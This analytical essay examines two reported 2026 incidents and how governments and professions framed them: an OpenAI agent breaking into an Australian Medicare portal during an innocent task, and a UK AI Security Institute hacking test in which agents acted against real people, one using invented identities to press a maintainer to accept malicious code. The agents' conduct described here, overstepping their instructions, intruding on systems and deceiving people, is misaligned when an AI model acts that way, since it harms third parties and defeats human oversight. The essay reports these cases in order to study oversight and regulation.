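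To Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, this was an intrusion. From OpenAI's perspective, it was an accident or a case of misalignment, because nobody had meant to break into anything and the agent had pursued an innocent task by means its developers had not intended.

OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia until 10 September. Its email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox where members of the public report weaknesses in the agency's systems. The agency's cybersecurity staff found the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. That was a reasonable way to handle a tip about a faulty server. But it was more alarming that a company's agent had gone looking for faults in government servers, and a team that maintains one agency's computers could do little about that.

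The prime minister's office, the national cyber offices and Australia's AI Safety Institute all heard about the issue nine days after the email, so calling it a security matter did not get it to senior security officials any faster than to the safety institute.

The government included both safety and security officials in the review that followed. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a page on a site that tracks such incidents, lists the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles intelligence and cyber defence, alongside the AI Safety Institute and others. One of the 18 recommendations is to consider mandatory "AI safety reporting, including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". The Medicare breach would fit either description. Another is to find ways to encourage reports of near misses, which safety engineers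 value because they reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also announced a new regulator, which both ABC News, in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), and Stanciuc, in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026), call a safety regulator. Stanciuc describes the new duty on companies as one to report hacks. Australian ministers thus responded to a security breach with a safety regulator, whereas British ministers had moved misalignment into a security institute.

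The review also suggested considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by models they develop. Computer crime laws generally require a person who meant to break in, and in this incident there was none. A "failure to prevent" offence would remove that requirement and treat a developer somewhat as safety law treats an employer whose machine injures someone. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Bot Mutiny adds that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident, and that ministers have committed only to considering the offence.

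In any country, the portal's owner would have to repair it, but responsibility for the agent would depend much more on the name and text of the rules. The table shows this for a similar breach by a leading developer's agent.

| Name or text | Who would deal with the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, 2023 founding paper | The institute, as a failure of control |
| UK AI Security Institute, press release of February 2025 | Nobody clearly, because no person used the AI as a weapon |
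| UK AI Security Institute, after Kyle's letter | The institute, as a risk from the models themselves |
| American center, six duties | Nobody clearly, if the model is American |
| Center for AI Security and Innovation, under H.R. 9363 | The director could examine it as a "flaw" |
| "Critical safety incident" laws in California, New York and Illinois | No report to the state, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small |
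| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, as a loss of control |
| Australia's planned laws | An AI safety regulator, probably |

### When the testers' own agents misbehaved

The other incident involved the body Britain had set up to look for such behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of hacking skills in late July, in which the institute ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities.

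The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people and organisations, spread across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed, but said the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

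The maintainer saw a familiar kind of attack, with fake accounts and a harmful file, while the institute saw a test that had gone wrong. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, combined both views when he wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked" others.

The causes the institute listed belong to different fields. The testers failed at security by leaving the internet open and having no system to watch the agents as they worked. They also made an ordinary mistake in setting up some tasks, which led an agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond its instructions. The agent kept looking for a way to finish and deceived people although nobody had told it to, which is evidence of misalignment. The faulty tasks do not fully explain this behavior, because some agents did the same when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. The institute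 could not be sure when the agent understood that the people were real.

The institute's security team noticed the unusual traffic, declared a "security incident" and stopped the runs within about an hour. The institute is analysing what happened "from both a cybersecurity and an AI alignment perspective" and checking past tests for behaviour it may have missed. It also plans an outside review by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models. If the institute had treated the event only as a security incident, it could have closed the matter once staff had restricted internet access.

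Under its 2023 remit, the institute would have handled the incident as a failure of control. Under the press release that announced its new name, it would not have been obvious whose job it was to deal with the behaviour, because no criminal was involved and the institute itself had chosen the test conditions. The institute could take up alignment without stretching its mandate because Kyle had added risks from models ten days after the release. Alignment also suits the science department, which houses the institute, better than it would suit a police force or a defence ministry.

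An investigation by the body that ran the test is not independent, whether that body is named for safety or security. Governments normally assign aviation accident investigations to people who neither flew nor built the airplane. METR's review would add some independence, although the two organisations are still working out its scope.

### Two professions, one set of incidents

The incidents of 2026 exposed an old division between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities. The TIME article *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, October 2026) described the two clashing over how to keep AI under control and who gets to decide whether it is safe.

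Kapoor and Narayanan describe two reactions to the incidents. AI safety researchers largely saw a crisis of alignment. They expect it to get worse as agents learn to reason covertly, and they expect more capable agents to do more damage. Cybersecurity practitioners largely saw companies that had neglected basic precautions, and did not think the attacks showed a new level of AI hacking skill. Kapoor and Narayanan side with the practitioners in calling the incidents "primarily a security story", and say that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But they agree with the safety researchers that new rules and research are urgent, because those methods will not contain more capable agents without more investment. They also want developers to be liable for what their agents do.

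Security engineers and alignment researchers disagree partly because they stop investigating an incident at different points. A security engineer looks for the control that failed, repairs it and checks that the same route no longer works. An alignment researcher also wants to know why the agent took that route, since the same tendency may appear somewhere else even after the repair. The engineer's approach is usually enough when a test measures one network for one week, but much less so when a company is about to give the same model thousands of other jobs.

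People on each side also feel excluded. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, briefed American senators on its dangers together with Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, two prominent voices on AI risk. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, complained that the briefing had left out cybersecurity, forensics and incident response. He wanted to move the conversation away from doom and miracle cures and back to the work at hand. Critics of the British renaming had made the opposite complaint, that security was taking over a subject that should include alignment and social harm.

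Even the vocabulary that AI safety and cybersecurity share is unreliable. *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, a LessWrong post by someone who teaches AI security, recalls that around 2020 neither the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, nor most cybersecurity professionals saw AI security as their problem. It says that security professionals who could help are now busy with compliance and their employers' reputations, and blames this largely on how people explain AI risks to them. An email about a "security vulnerability" will reach such a professional, as it did at Services Australia, without conveying that an AI agent has escaped its developer's control.

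Some researchers have tried to combine the two diagnoses. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which had 420 signatories in October, presents the incidents both as evidence that alignment matters and as an irresponsible lapse in standard security practice. The signatories ask organisations to keep AI models with hacking abilities off the internet at first. They also want an international body to set standards for alignment and containment, and developers to report containment failures to that body and eventually to the public.

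The two incidents show why the signatories wanted both. Disconnecting the British institute's agents would have stopped them from reaching the software project, but would have made the test less realistic. The agent in Australia was looking up medical spending, which probably required internet access. Its developer could have limited where it went and what it could do there, but any agent that does useful work online will come across websites with weak defences. Someone then has to predict whether it will leave them alone, and the signatories say that people's ability to do this is still limited.
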